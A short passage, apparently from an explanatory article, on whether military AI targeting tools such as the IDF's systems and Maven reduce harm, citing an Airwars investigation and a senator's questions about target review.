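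The IDF says its tools make errors less likely, but it hasn't published results that outside researchers could check. Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early US use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. That finding concerns an earlier version of Maven and doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

The logs may never become public, because they would reveal intelligence methods. A government could still publish totals, such as the share of nominations that analysts removed at each priority level. In July 2026, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth what procedures exist for reviewing a target after an analyst questions it, and why the Minab school had stayed on the list for years.
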